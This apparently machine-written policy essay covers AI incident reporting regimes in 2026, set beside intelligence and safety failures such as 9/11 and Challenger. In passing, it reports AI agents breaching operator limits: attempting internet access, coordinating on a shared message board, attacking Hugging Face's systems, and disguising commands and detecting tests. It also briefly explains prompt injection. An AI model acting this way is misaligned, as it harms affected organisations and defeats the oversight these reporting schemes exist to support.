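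Open-weight models are a problem for all these regimes because their developers can't see the incidents they would need to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model, and they would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting. New York's law instead selects models by training cost and computing power.

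### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal testing office, published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as a significant, "uninstructed" breach of the operator's limits, which can be implicit policies as well as technical controls. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

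"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In a prompt injection, someone hides commands in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. An investigator therefore has to know why the agent acted before classifying the event.

What the guidance calls a control near miss happens at an earlier stage than the near misses Easterly has in mind, such as the Hugging Face attack. Under the guidance, that attack is a full control incident, while an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May looks like a control near miss. If the guidance had existed in May and OpenAI had reported what its staff noticed late that month, the government could have learned of it more than six weeks before the attack. But someone at OpenAI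 would first have had to recognise that the discovery was worth reporting.

A cyber incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with an AI system. NIST staff had been working on a similar distinction since at least the spring. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. An event can be both a cyber and a control incident. Hugging Face suffered a cyber incident, while OpenAI had a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident, but no one's system was compromised.

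This difference affects who has to report. Cyber rules usually place the duty on the victim. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* describes a federal rule that would give companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. The rule was still under review in October and will probably take effect in early 2027. But a victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it when it disclosed the intrusion, so its report alone would have described what looked like an ordinary crime.

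The October guidance therefore asks the developer to report as well. After meeting its legal duties, the developer should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's testing office and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised machines would not explain its behaviour. The developer should also notify the affected organisations, share timelines and transcripts with their responders, and tell the public where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that public disclosure should come as early as feasible.

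The definitions are the guidance's most useful contribution, since reports can be compared only if companies count the same things. Its weakness is that companies are free to ignore it. TechRadar's contributor also complains that the guidance gives little help to victims. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time.

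### Other federal channels

The White House has demanded more than the guidance asks. In October its Super Intelligence Force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the government had not said how it would check compliance or punish a refusal. The Force then assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design the reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The process would cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, a wider scope than the October guidance has.

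Two months later, the process was still being developed. On 12 November Michael reported progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, had said it was considering making reports compulsory. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September and agreed dates for some of their commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates for outside auditors, internal monitoring teams and board reviews, but none for a federal reporting system. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

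The June executive order gives the government a different kind of information, through 30 days of voluntary access to a model before release. Officials can use that time to find and fix weaknesses the model might exploit. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Michael told an audience OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all agreed this was a good idea. In a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council, Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues said that a developer in a hurry can skip the review, and that the classified test criteria make it hard to agree on expectations with industry. They also said 30 days may be too short, because the government had taken about two months to coordinate its response to Mythos.

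Early access would let officials test what a model can do, but they would learn what it had done in the developer's tests the previous month only if the developer volunteered that too.

In July the government also set up a coordination group under the June order, made up of AI developers and companies that run essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. According to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, members share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found and try not to duplicate each other's work. Developers of open-source models take part, but the White House's cyber director would not name them. The group is the closest existing equivalent to the industry half of Easterly's council, but it deals with software flaws, so a developer worried by an agent's behaviour would have to raise it somewhere else.

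Companies share information about cyber threats partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some legal claims when they do. The Act has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has since revived it, but only until 11 December 2026. The House wants to renew it until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

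Even a long renewal of the Act would leave some reports of AI incidents uncovered. The Act covers technical signs of cyber threats and measures to defend against them, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A report that a model had invented a murder and told the police would probably contain neither.

### Why would a company tell the truth?

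GovAI makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU regimes. Two would require companies to also report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three would help investigators find out what happened: independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and rules on which data developers must keep. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whose agents were in its systems. GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and wants someone to check that they do and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Finally, it recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

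Of the seven, the extension to near misses matters most for early warning. Rules that require reports only after someone is killed or injured cannot collect weak signals, because by then the danger is no longer in doubt. But including near misses would produce far more reports, perhaps more than a state emergency office could read closely. The National Law Review account of the October guidance mentions severity scoring, which would help officials decide which reports to read first.

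The main objection to candid reporting is that it exposes the company to legal risk. As Hoefer explains, a good report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same facts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made public the number of incidents the company disclosed to state investigators. The National Law Review article, by a lawyer, notes that the October guidance does not mention legal privilege, and advises companies to have counsel direct their incident investigations where appropriate. This can keep the findings out of court, but it can also make companies less willing to share them.

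The federal government has made this problem worse by putting enforcers close to the people who want the reports. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, sits on the Force. A company that makes a frank report to Michael has to assume that both agencies might read it.

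The argument for a safe harbour is that without one, the government gets fewer and later reports, and so loses many of the facts it hoped to use in enforcement. Officials seem to have accepted part of this. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reported that at the November meeting they urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. CNA's account of the same meeting mentions legal protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether AI developers would benefit. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict when regulators can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it, and the government has agreed to explore the idea.

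A federal agency can promise not to use a report against the company that filed it, but that promise does not bind California or a private plaintiff. Wider protection would need legislation, and it could let a reckless company gain immunity by reporting what it had done. Aviation has faced a version of this problem for fifty years.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

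The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year but soon realised that pilots would not confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding each report to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

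FAA rules give two protections to pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The agency cannot use a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the act was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years.

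ASRS has received around two million reports and issued thousands of safety alerts, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because flying in the United States became much safer over decades when aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. The strongest evidence for ASRS is that people keep using it, so investigators learn about near misses they would otherwise never hear about.

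NASA's independence is the easiest part to copy. The closest match in the October guidance is NIST's testing office, which writes standards and has no power to punish companies. However, the NSA would receive the same reports, and the White House has sought informal reports from the testing office's staff. Anonymity would be harder to copy because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Readers of an account of the Hugging Face attack would still recognize OpenAI if its name were removed.

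ASRS may work better as a model for employees than for companies. An engineer who found agents exchanging messages on a shared server could report it without waiting for management to decide that it mattered. The engineer could remain anonymous, particularly in a large team, even if the company were identifiable. Aviation's exception for accidents is also worth keeping, because it would allow generous protection for a near miss like the one in May while leaving an attack like July's open to investigation and lawsuits. Companies would then have an incentive to report problems while they are still small.

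### Who sees all the reports?

The Super Intelligence Force comes closest to the access Easterly's council would need. It has demanded reports from every developer, and Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, can compare them with intelligence about foreign AI. But the force's reporting process is unfinished, and it doesn't automatically receive reports made to other governments. California is allowed to share reports with federal officials but doesn't have to. The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from companies that sell in Europe, but it doesn't see American intelligence or most near misses.

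Developers also exchange information among themselves. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuous exchange for learning and prevention from formal reports to a government authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one such exchange for its members. Sharing of this kind can help a company fix a weakness that a rival has already found, but it doesn't give officials a record they can act on.

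Some of the broadest counts of 2026's incidents therefore came from outside government, from sources such as METR and a TechRadar contributor who counted more than 80 by going through companies' reports and other documented cases. They could count only what somebody had chosen to publish or had failed to hide. An official with all the confidential reports would see more, but would first have to work out which ones described the same event. The Hugging Face attack, for example, could appear as a control incident in OpenAI's report to NIST, a cyber incident in the victim's report to CISA, and a serious incident in the EU's files.

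## Did 9/11 happen because nobody put the warnings together?

The failure to put the warnings together only partly explains 9/11. In the summer of 2001, nobody connected the suspects the CIA and FBI were investigating with the general warnings of an attack by al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network. A White House group was already meeting to discuss those warnings, but it did not have the reports on the suspects, and it never told the agencies responsible for domestic security what to do.

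### What officials knew in the summer of 2001

The most detailed account is the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the official inquiry's report. Reports of planned attacks rose sharply in the spring of 2001 and peaked in June and July, when analysts expected something "spectacular" with heavy casualties. Few of the reports gave a date, a target or a method, and most pointed overseas, so the government concentrated its efforts there. It moved warships out of Bahrain, closed its embassy in Yemen and worked with other countries to break up al Qaeda cells, but did far less at home. The Commission later could not say for certain whether these reports were connected to the 9/11 plot.

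President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts responded on 6 August with an item in his daily brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack on American soil. Most of it was history, but it also mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. Bush told the Commission he had found the investigations heartening.

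| Evidence | Who had it | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a "spectacular" attack | The president, senior officials and White House counterterrorism staff | They were vague, and most pointed overseas |
| The 6 August brief | The president and a handful of officials | Bush read it as history; the version for a wider group left out the hijackings; nobody called a meeting about it |
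| Two al Qaeda operatives with US visas | The CIA from early 2000, the FBI from August 2001 | The CIA did not tell the FBI, which later treated the search as routine |
| The Phoenix memo on flight schools | FBI agents in Phoenix and New York | The managers it was addressed to did not see it until after the attacks, and New York took no action |
| The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui | The FBI in Minneapolis, then FBI headquarters and the CIA | Headquarters thought the evidence too weak for a search; Tenet regarded it as the FBI's case |
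| Reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was sending recruits to the US | Separate parts of the CIA | Nobody matched him with "Mukhtar", a plotter in other reports, even after a cable gave that as his nickname |

The two operatives were Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom the CIA had tracked to an al Qaeda gathering in Malaysia, and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who met him there. By March 2000 the agency had information that Mihdhar held an American visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. More than 50 CIA officials had access to it, according to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*. On 11 June 2001, CIA and FBI staff met in New York and looked at photographs from Malaysia. FBI agents asked why anyone had been following these men. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa and the flight but said nothing, because he believed he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions.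 An FBI analyst assumed the CIA analyst would have spoken up if he knew anything. Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

The right people had met, but the information still did not reach the agents who needed it. In August, another FBI analyst who was reviewing the old cables in her free time understood their significance. The FBI marked the search for Mihdhar "routine", which allowed 30 days, and assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced investigator asked to join, but a colleague kept him out because she had misread the rules on sharing intelligence. The investigator replied by email that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission thought a bigger search might have found the two men, who had used their real names in the United States, but that this would have taken luck as well as skill.

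Moussaoui attracted attention because he knew little about flying but wanted to practise on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him in mid-August for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis agents suspected a planned hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters did not think the agents could link him to a foreign power, as the law required for an intelligence warrant. When a headquarters agent complained about the alarming tone of the request, a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen.

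Before the attacks, American investigators already had a cooperating witness, the convicted terrorist Ahmed Ressam, who could have identified Moussaoui. Ressam recognised him afterwards as someone he had seen in the Afghan training camps, and the 9/11 Commission believed that an earlier identification would have ended the deadlock over the search. The Phoenix memo would have helped less. Its author feared that terrorists would put explosives on an airliner. The Commission did not think that acting on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously.

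### Imagination was one failure of four

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) divides the government's failures into imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Easterly cites only imagination. Yet several officials had imagined something like 9/11. In 1999, aviation security analysts considered a suicide hijacking but thought it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners thought of an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic and distracting.

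The government did not routinely turn such ideas into warnings, although intelligence agencies had developed a method for doing so after Pearl Harbor, mainly for use against the Soviet Union. Analysts worked out how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, listed the signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collected intelligence on those signs, and looked for defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do this for attacks using aircraft. The Commission believed that if it had, analysts would soon have noticed that terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. They could then have added flight training to their list of signs, which would have given somebody a reason to connect the Phoenix memo with Moussaoui. The Commission concluded that these methods "were not really tried", rather than that they had failed. This is good evidence for the indications-and-warning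 approach that Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly have applied to AI.

Flight training seems an obvious sign to watch for partly because we now know about the attacks. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, or more. A list of signs long enough to cover every theory would have produced many matches.

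The policy failure was that leaders who knew about al Qaeda did not think it justified drastic action. Before 9/11 the network and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and officials under both Clinton and Bush regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where it was based, as practically inconceivable. Clarke, who had pressed for stronger measures, admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the Bush administration had acted on it immediately.

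One of the weak capabilities was the FBI's inability to connect what its field agents learned with national priorities. Its acting director did not hear of the Moussaoui arrest or the search for the two operatives until 11 September. The CIA had taken the figure of 70 investigations from the FBI, and nobody checked what it was based on. On management, the 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician in charge. Tenet had tried to take charge in 1998 with a memo declaring that "we are at war", but the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it applied to the other agencies.

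A body that pools reports could correct some of the management failure and, with the right methods, some of the failure of imagination. It could do little about the failures of policy and capabilities.

### The council that already existed

The White House group was the Counterterrorism Security Group. Clarke chaired it, and it included officials from the CIA, the FBI and the State Department. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, called it the "nerve center" of the government's response. On 17 May 2001 the first item on its agenda was a possible bin Laden operation in the United States. An anonymous caller had warned an American embassy of one, but nobody could corroborate the tip.

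On 5 July Clarke brought in officials from domestic agencies, including the immigration service, customs, the coast guard and the aviation regulator, for a briefing that focused on overseas threats. Several attendees understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send warnings to their field offices. A White House official remembered asking them to do what they could within the rules on secrecy. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could pass on, and never got one. Clarke's deputy later said the group had not told agencies how to respond. Agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, but domestic agencies did not, and nobody told them to write one.

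Clarke and his staff saw a great deal of intelligence, but not what the CIA, FBI and NSA kept to themselves, which included most of the information on Moussaoui, Mihdhar and Hazmi. Easterly's council would have the same weakness, since it would depend on what its members chose to share.

The best evidence that such meetings help comes from December 1999, when the government feared attacks around the new year. Jordan had arrested 16 people over a bomb plot, and a customs inspector in Washington State had caught Ressam with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004), Clarke's group met daily, and FBI officials, who normally shared very little, briefed cabinet members in person about their investigations. Clinton's national security adviser said the officials found it hard to withhold information from people of that rank. This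 supports Easterly's emphasis on frequent meetings and senior attention.

However, the alert appears to have played no part in Ressam's arrest. The inspector said she had relied on her training and experience. On 3 January 2000, al Qaeda tried to blow up an American warship, USS The Sullivans, in Yemen. The attackers' boat sank under the weight of its explosives, and the Americans did not learn of the attempt. That same week the CIA was tracking Mihdhar and watching the men he met in Malaysia, including Hazmi, whom it had not yet identified. It had told the national security adviser and the director of the FBI about the gathering, but it lost Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok, and they flew on to Los Angeles. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit later acknowledged that his overworked staff had perhaps let up after the strain of the alert. Daily meetings at the top of government did not prevent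 the attempted attack or keep the CIA from losing the two men.

By 2001, Clarke's group no longer reported straight to cabinet members, because Rice had made it report through their deputies, as other committees did. Cabinet-level officials did not meet to discuss al Qaeda until 4 September. The public also knew much less. Ressam's arrest had been front-page news, and worried citizens had swamped FBI offices with calls, but almost everything about the threat in the summer of 2001 was secret. Easterly's design would restore the direct line to a senior official, but her classified assessments would leave the public as uninformed as it was in 2001.

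### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Roberta Wohlstetter framed this debate in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. She found that signs of a Japanese attack had circulated inside the American government, but among so many irrelevant and contradictory reports that officials could not tell which ones mattered. Before the event, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". If she is right, collecting more reports can make the important ones harder to recognize.

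Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once it is known to have happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it experimentally in 1975. He gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some of them nothing about the result and told each of the others that one of the four had happened. Then he asked how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average, while those told the British had won put it at more than half. When Fischhoff asked other participants to answer as if they did not know the result, their estimates were still too high. People also judged details to be more relevant when they fitted the ending they had heard.

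Hindsight bias is a good reason to distrust how clear the Phoenix memo seems now. But it can't account for the Minneapolis supervisor's remark about the World Trade Center or the angry FBI email, because both date from before the attacks. Such records are the fairest evidence of what people could have known.

Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that in the best-known cases, the leaders who received intelligence usually made the most serious mistakes, rather than the people who gathered it. He also argued that the usual remedies create new problems. If analysts always present the worst case, leaders will spend heavily on dangers that never arrive or learn to discount the warnings. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the majority every time, colleagues will start to treat the dissent as a ritual. Both objections apply to a council that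 asks for the most dangerous plausible story every week.

Erik Dahl, who has studied both successful and failed warnings, is less pessimistic. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020), he argues that broad warnings are common and rarely sufficient. To prevent a disaster, leaders need specific, credible information that they can act on, and they must be willing to listen. In January 2019, for instance, the Director of National Intelligence warned that the world was vulnerable to a pandemic, but in the same testimony he warned of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Dahl thinks Bush's team was unreceptive to warnings in 2001. The evidence for that is mixed, since Bush had asked whether the threats pointed to the United States, but nobody told him of a specific plot that he could act to stop.

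Wohlstetter and Dahl explain the response to the general threat reports well, but they are less helpful on Mihdhar and Hazmi. The information about those two men was fairly specific, and the main obstacles were the rules and habits of two agencies. The Hoover Institution's essay attributes 23 missed opportunities to organisations built for the Cold War. Only 6 per cent of FBI staff worked on counterterrorism in 2001, and the bureau had always put solving past crimes ahead of preventing attacks.

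### Do signals really cluster before a failure?

These accounts mostly start from a disaster and work backwards, so they can't show how often similar signs appeared when no disaster followed. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tried to find out. They collected US State Department cables concerning Iran and Afghanistan from 1973 until 1979, when the Shah fell and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Removing duplicates and damaged texts left about 31,300 cables on Iran and 14,200 on Afghanistan. For comparison, they treated the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as a period of successful intelligence.

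A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so cables with similar content had similar numbers. The researchers looked for signals in the noise by searching overlapping 90-day periods for outliers, cables unlike the others around them. They then calculated the average and spread of the cables' meanings in each 30-day period and searched for abrupt changes, which could be dots that analysts could have connected.

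Outliers appeared throughout the period and were slightly more common in its first half than just before the crises. Some of the early ones described student protests in Iran that did not grow into a wider threat, so the analysts who raised no alarm were right. Abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were not exceptional compared with earlier fluctuations. Kern and colleagues conclude that clear indicators are not always available before a failure, and suggest that analysts study what is normal and then look for departures from it.

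The test is rougher than that conclusion suggests. It identifies unusual cables, which aren't necessarily ominous, and one of the strongest outliers concerned dried apricots. It could also miss many similar warnings, because cables that resemble one another don't count as outliers. The reports of summer 2001 might have registered only as a change in the average. The data also exclude most of the secret intelligence. The study therefore can't show that useful warnings were absent in 1979, but it does show why anyone who finds an ominous message in the files after a disaster should check how many similar ones arrived in quiet years.

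### What happened after the government built a centre

In 2004 Congress made the new National Counterterrorism Center responsible for combining all the government's intelligence on terrorism. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. Feinstein and Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the attack failed only because the bomb did not explode.

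This time the government had a specific warning about a named person. Abdulmutallab's father had met American officials, and embassy staff in Nigeria recommended putting the son on the No Fly List, but officials at CIA headquarters and the new centre decided the evidence did not meet the standard. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, 12 of which concern why nobody connected the relevant intelligence. The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was set up wrongly. Analysts across the government were concentrating on threats to American interests in Yemen, where the plot originated, and gave less thought to an attack on the United States, which was much the same mistake their predecessors had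 made in 2001.

The committee found that the centre had "the responsibility and the capability" to connect the reports, but lacked the organisation and staff to do so. No agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, even though Congress had created one for roughly that purpose. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* reports a slightly different explanation from the administration, which said that agencies had shared the intelligence this time but had not understood it. The committee thought that some of the old problems with sharing remained.

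The Abdulmutallab case shows that an office given the job of combining intelligence also needs analysts with time to follow up weak leads, and a standard of evidence that lets them act on what they find. One failure doesn't prove that the centre was useless, because plots that it helped to stop would attract less attention. The committee also acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials had told it that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more urgent.

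### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI tend to make 2001 sound simpler than it was. Many counterterrorism officials were desperate that summer, and two at the CIA considered resigning so that they could go public. Yet Easterly writes in the Oman Observer that the information was there but the urgency to understand it came only in hindsight. The FBI had one agent's theory about flight schools and, less than a month before the attacks, one suspicious student. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, overstates this evidence when it claims that the FBI had the intelligence it needed to determine months in advance that terrorists were training for attacks using aircraft. But the group is right that a disaster can be foreseeable even if nothing like it has happened before, since aviation analysts had described a suicide hijacking two years before the attacks.

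The strongest parallel is with OpenAI, where one team knew about the AI agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents did, much as FBI agents in Minneapolis understood Moussaoui better than their superiors did. In 2001 there was also a gap between agencies' responsibilities. The foreign agencies watched for threats abroad while the domestic ones waited for evidence of terrorists already living in the country, and nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack from within. An AI agent that misbehaves without breaking into anything can fall into a similar gap, because the government's existing information exchanges mostly deal with software flaws and cyberattacks.

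In other respects AI should be easier to investigate. Al Qaeda concealed its plans and could change them if it noticed that someone was watching. An AI developer can read its agents' transcripts, repeat a test under different conditions and find out within days whether a worrying result was a fluke. This advantage is limited, since some models can detect that they are being tested and some agents have disguised their commands. It disappears when the danger comes from people who misuse AI, or from foreign developers who hide what their models can do.

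Access to the evidence is a bigger problem for AI than it was before 9/11. In 2001 the most important American evidence was in government files, and a president could have ordered the agencies to share it, though Tenet's memo suggests that one order might not have been enough. In 2026 most of the evidence about AI risk belongs to private companies. A company's representative on Easterly's council might keep quiet on a lawyer's advice, not because of a misunderstanding about his duties like the CIA analyst's in New York.

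Officials in 2001 also knew what an al Qaeda attack looked like. The network had bombed two embassies and a warship, and terrorists had tried to destroy the World Trade Center with a truck bomb in 1993. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so any list of warning signs will rest more on conjecture. Such a list can still be useful. American analysts spent decades watching for a Soviet surprise attack, and they could say in advance what signs they were looking for. But because no attack came, they could not learn which signs were reliable. A confident analysis can also be wrong, as the United States learned when it searched Iraq for the weapons it expected to find.

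## Do Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima teach the same lesson?

The three cases teach partly the same lesson. In each, someone put together a serious warning and delivered it to people who could have acted, but they carried on. Better pooling of reports might have helped before Challenger and the financial crisis, but would probably have made little difference at Fukushima. In the Oman Observer, Easterly cites each case in a single sentence as an example of institutions discounting evidence because acting on it seems costly or alarmist.

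| Step | Challenger, 1986 | Financial crisis, 2008 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Engineers inspected the rockets after each flight and recorded the damage | Regulators saw bad lending but not who would bear the losses | The operator calculated the tsunami risk itself |
| Combining | Nobody compared damaged and undamaged flights by temperature | Nobody had a full picture of banks' exposure to one another | The operator and the regulator both knew the main facts |
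| Interpreting | Engineers and managers disagreed | Officials expected the damage to stay contained | Managers wanted more research |
| Warning | Reached middle managers but not senior officials | Reached the Federal Reserve years earlier | Reached the operator's executives in 2008 |
| Acting | Managers approved the launch | The Federal Reserve wrote broad mortgage rules only in 2008 | The operator postponed stronger defences |

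### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had worried about these seals for months. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice-president in writing that a failure could kill the crew. In October a colleague opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!"

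In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repairs were unfinished. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked a Thiokol engineer why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, called the entry an error.

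On 27 January, forecasters expected about 31°F (just below freezing) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission, a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

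Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company recommended launching. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening it had ended up trying to show that the flight was unsafe. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

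The managers had also looked only at flights where O-rings had suffered damage. Because some damage had occurred at 53°F and some at 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter. When the Presidential Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA's former head of reliability said "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), which suggests that the agency was unlikely to notice the omission.

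In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the record of 23 earlier flights to estimate that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. The first figure is uncertain, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature. But if it is roughly right, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, and if it had, the managers would have taken that as further evidence that the seals were safe. Even a perfect analysis could not have given them the proof they were asking for. Even a 2 per cent risk per flight would give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one disaster in fifty flights.

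A better comparison might still have changed the decision. Thiokol's final message called the temperature data "not conclusive", according to the paper's introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The full record would have made that hard to write. Cherry wonders whether even the incomplete data would have revealed the pattern if the flight at 75°F had damaged one O-ring instead of two.

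The engineers' objection also never reached the two senior officials in charge of the launch. The director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters heard at five in the morning that a concern had been raised and resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. That is easy to say after a disaster, but a NASA manager had recommended that evening telling one of the two senior officials, and the manager's boss decided against it.

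### How a fault becomes normal

The commission blamed poor communication and flawed decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Vaughan asked why managers went ahead despite a warning, and concluded that they had made a disastrous mistake without breaking NASA's rules. She attributes this to the normalisation of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as the process by which departures from safety standards become ingrained in an organisation.

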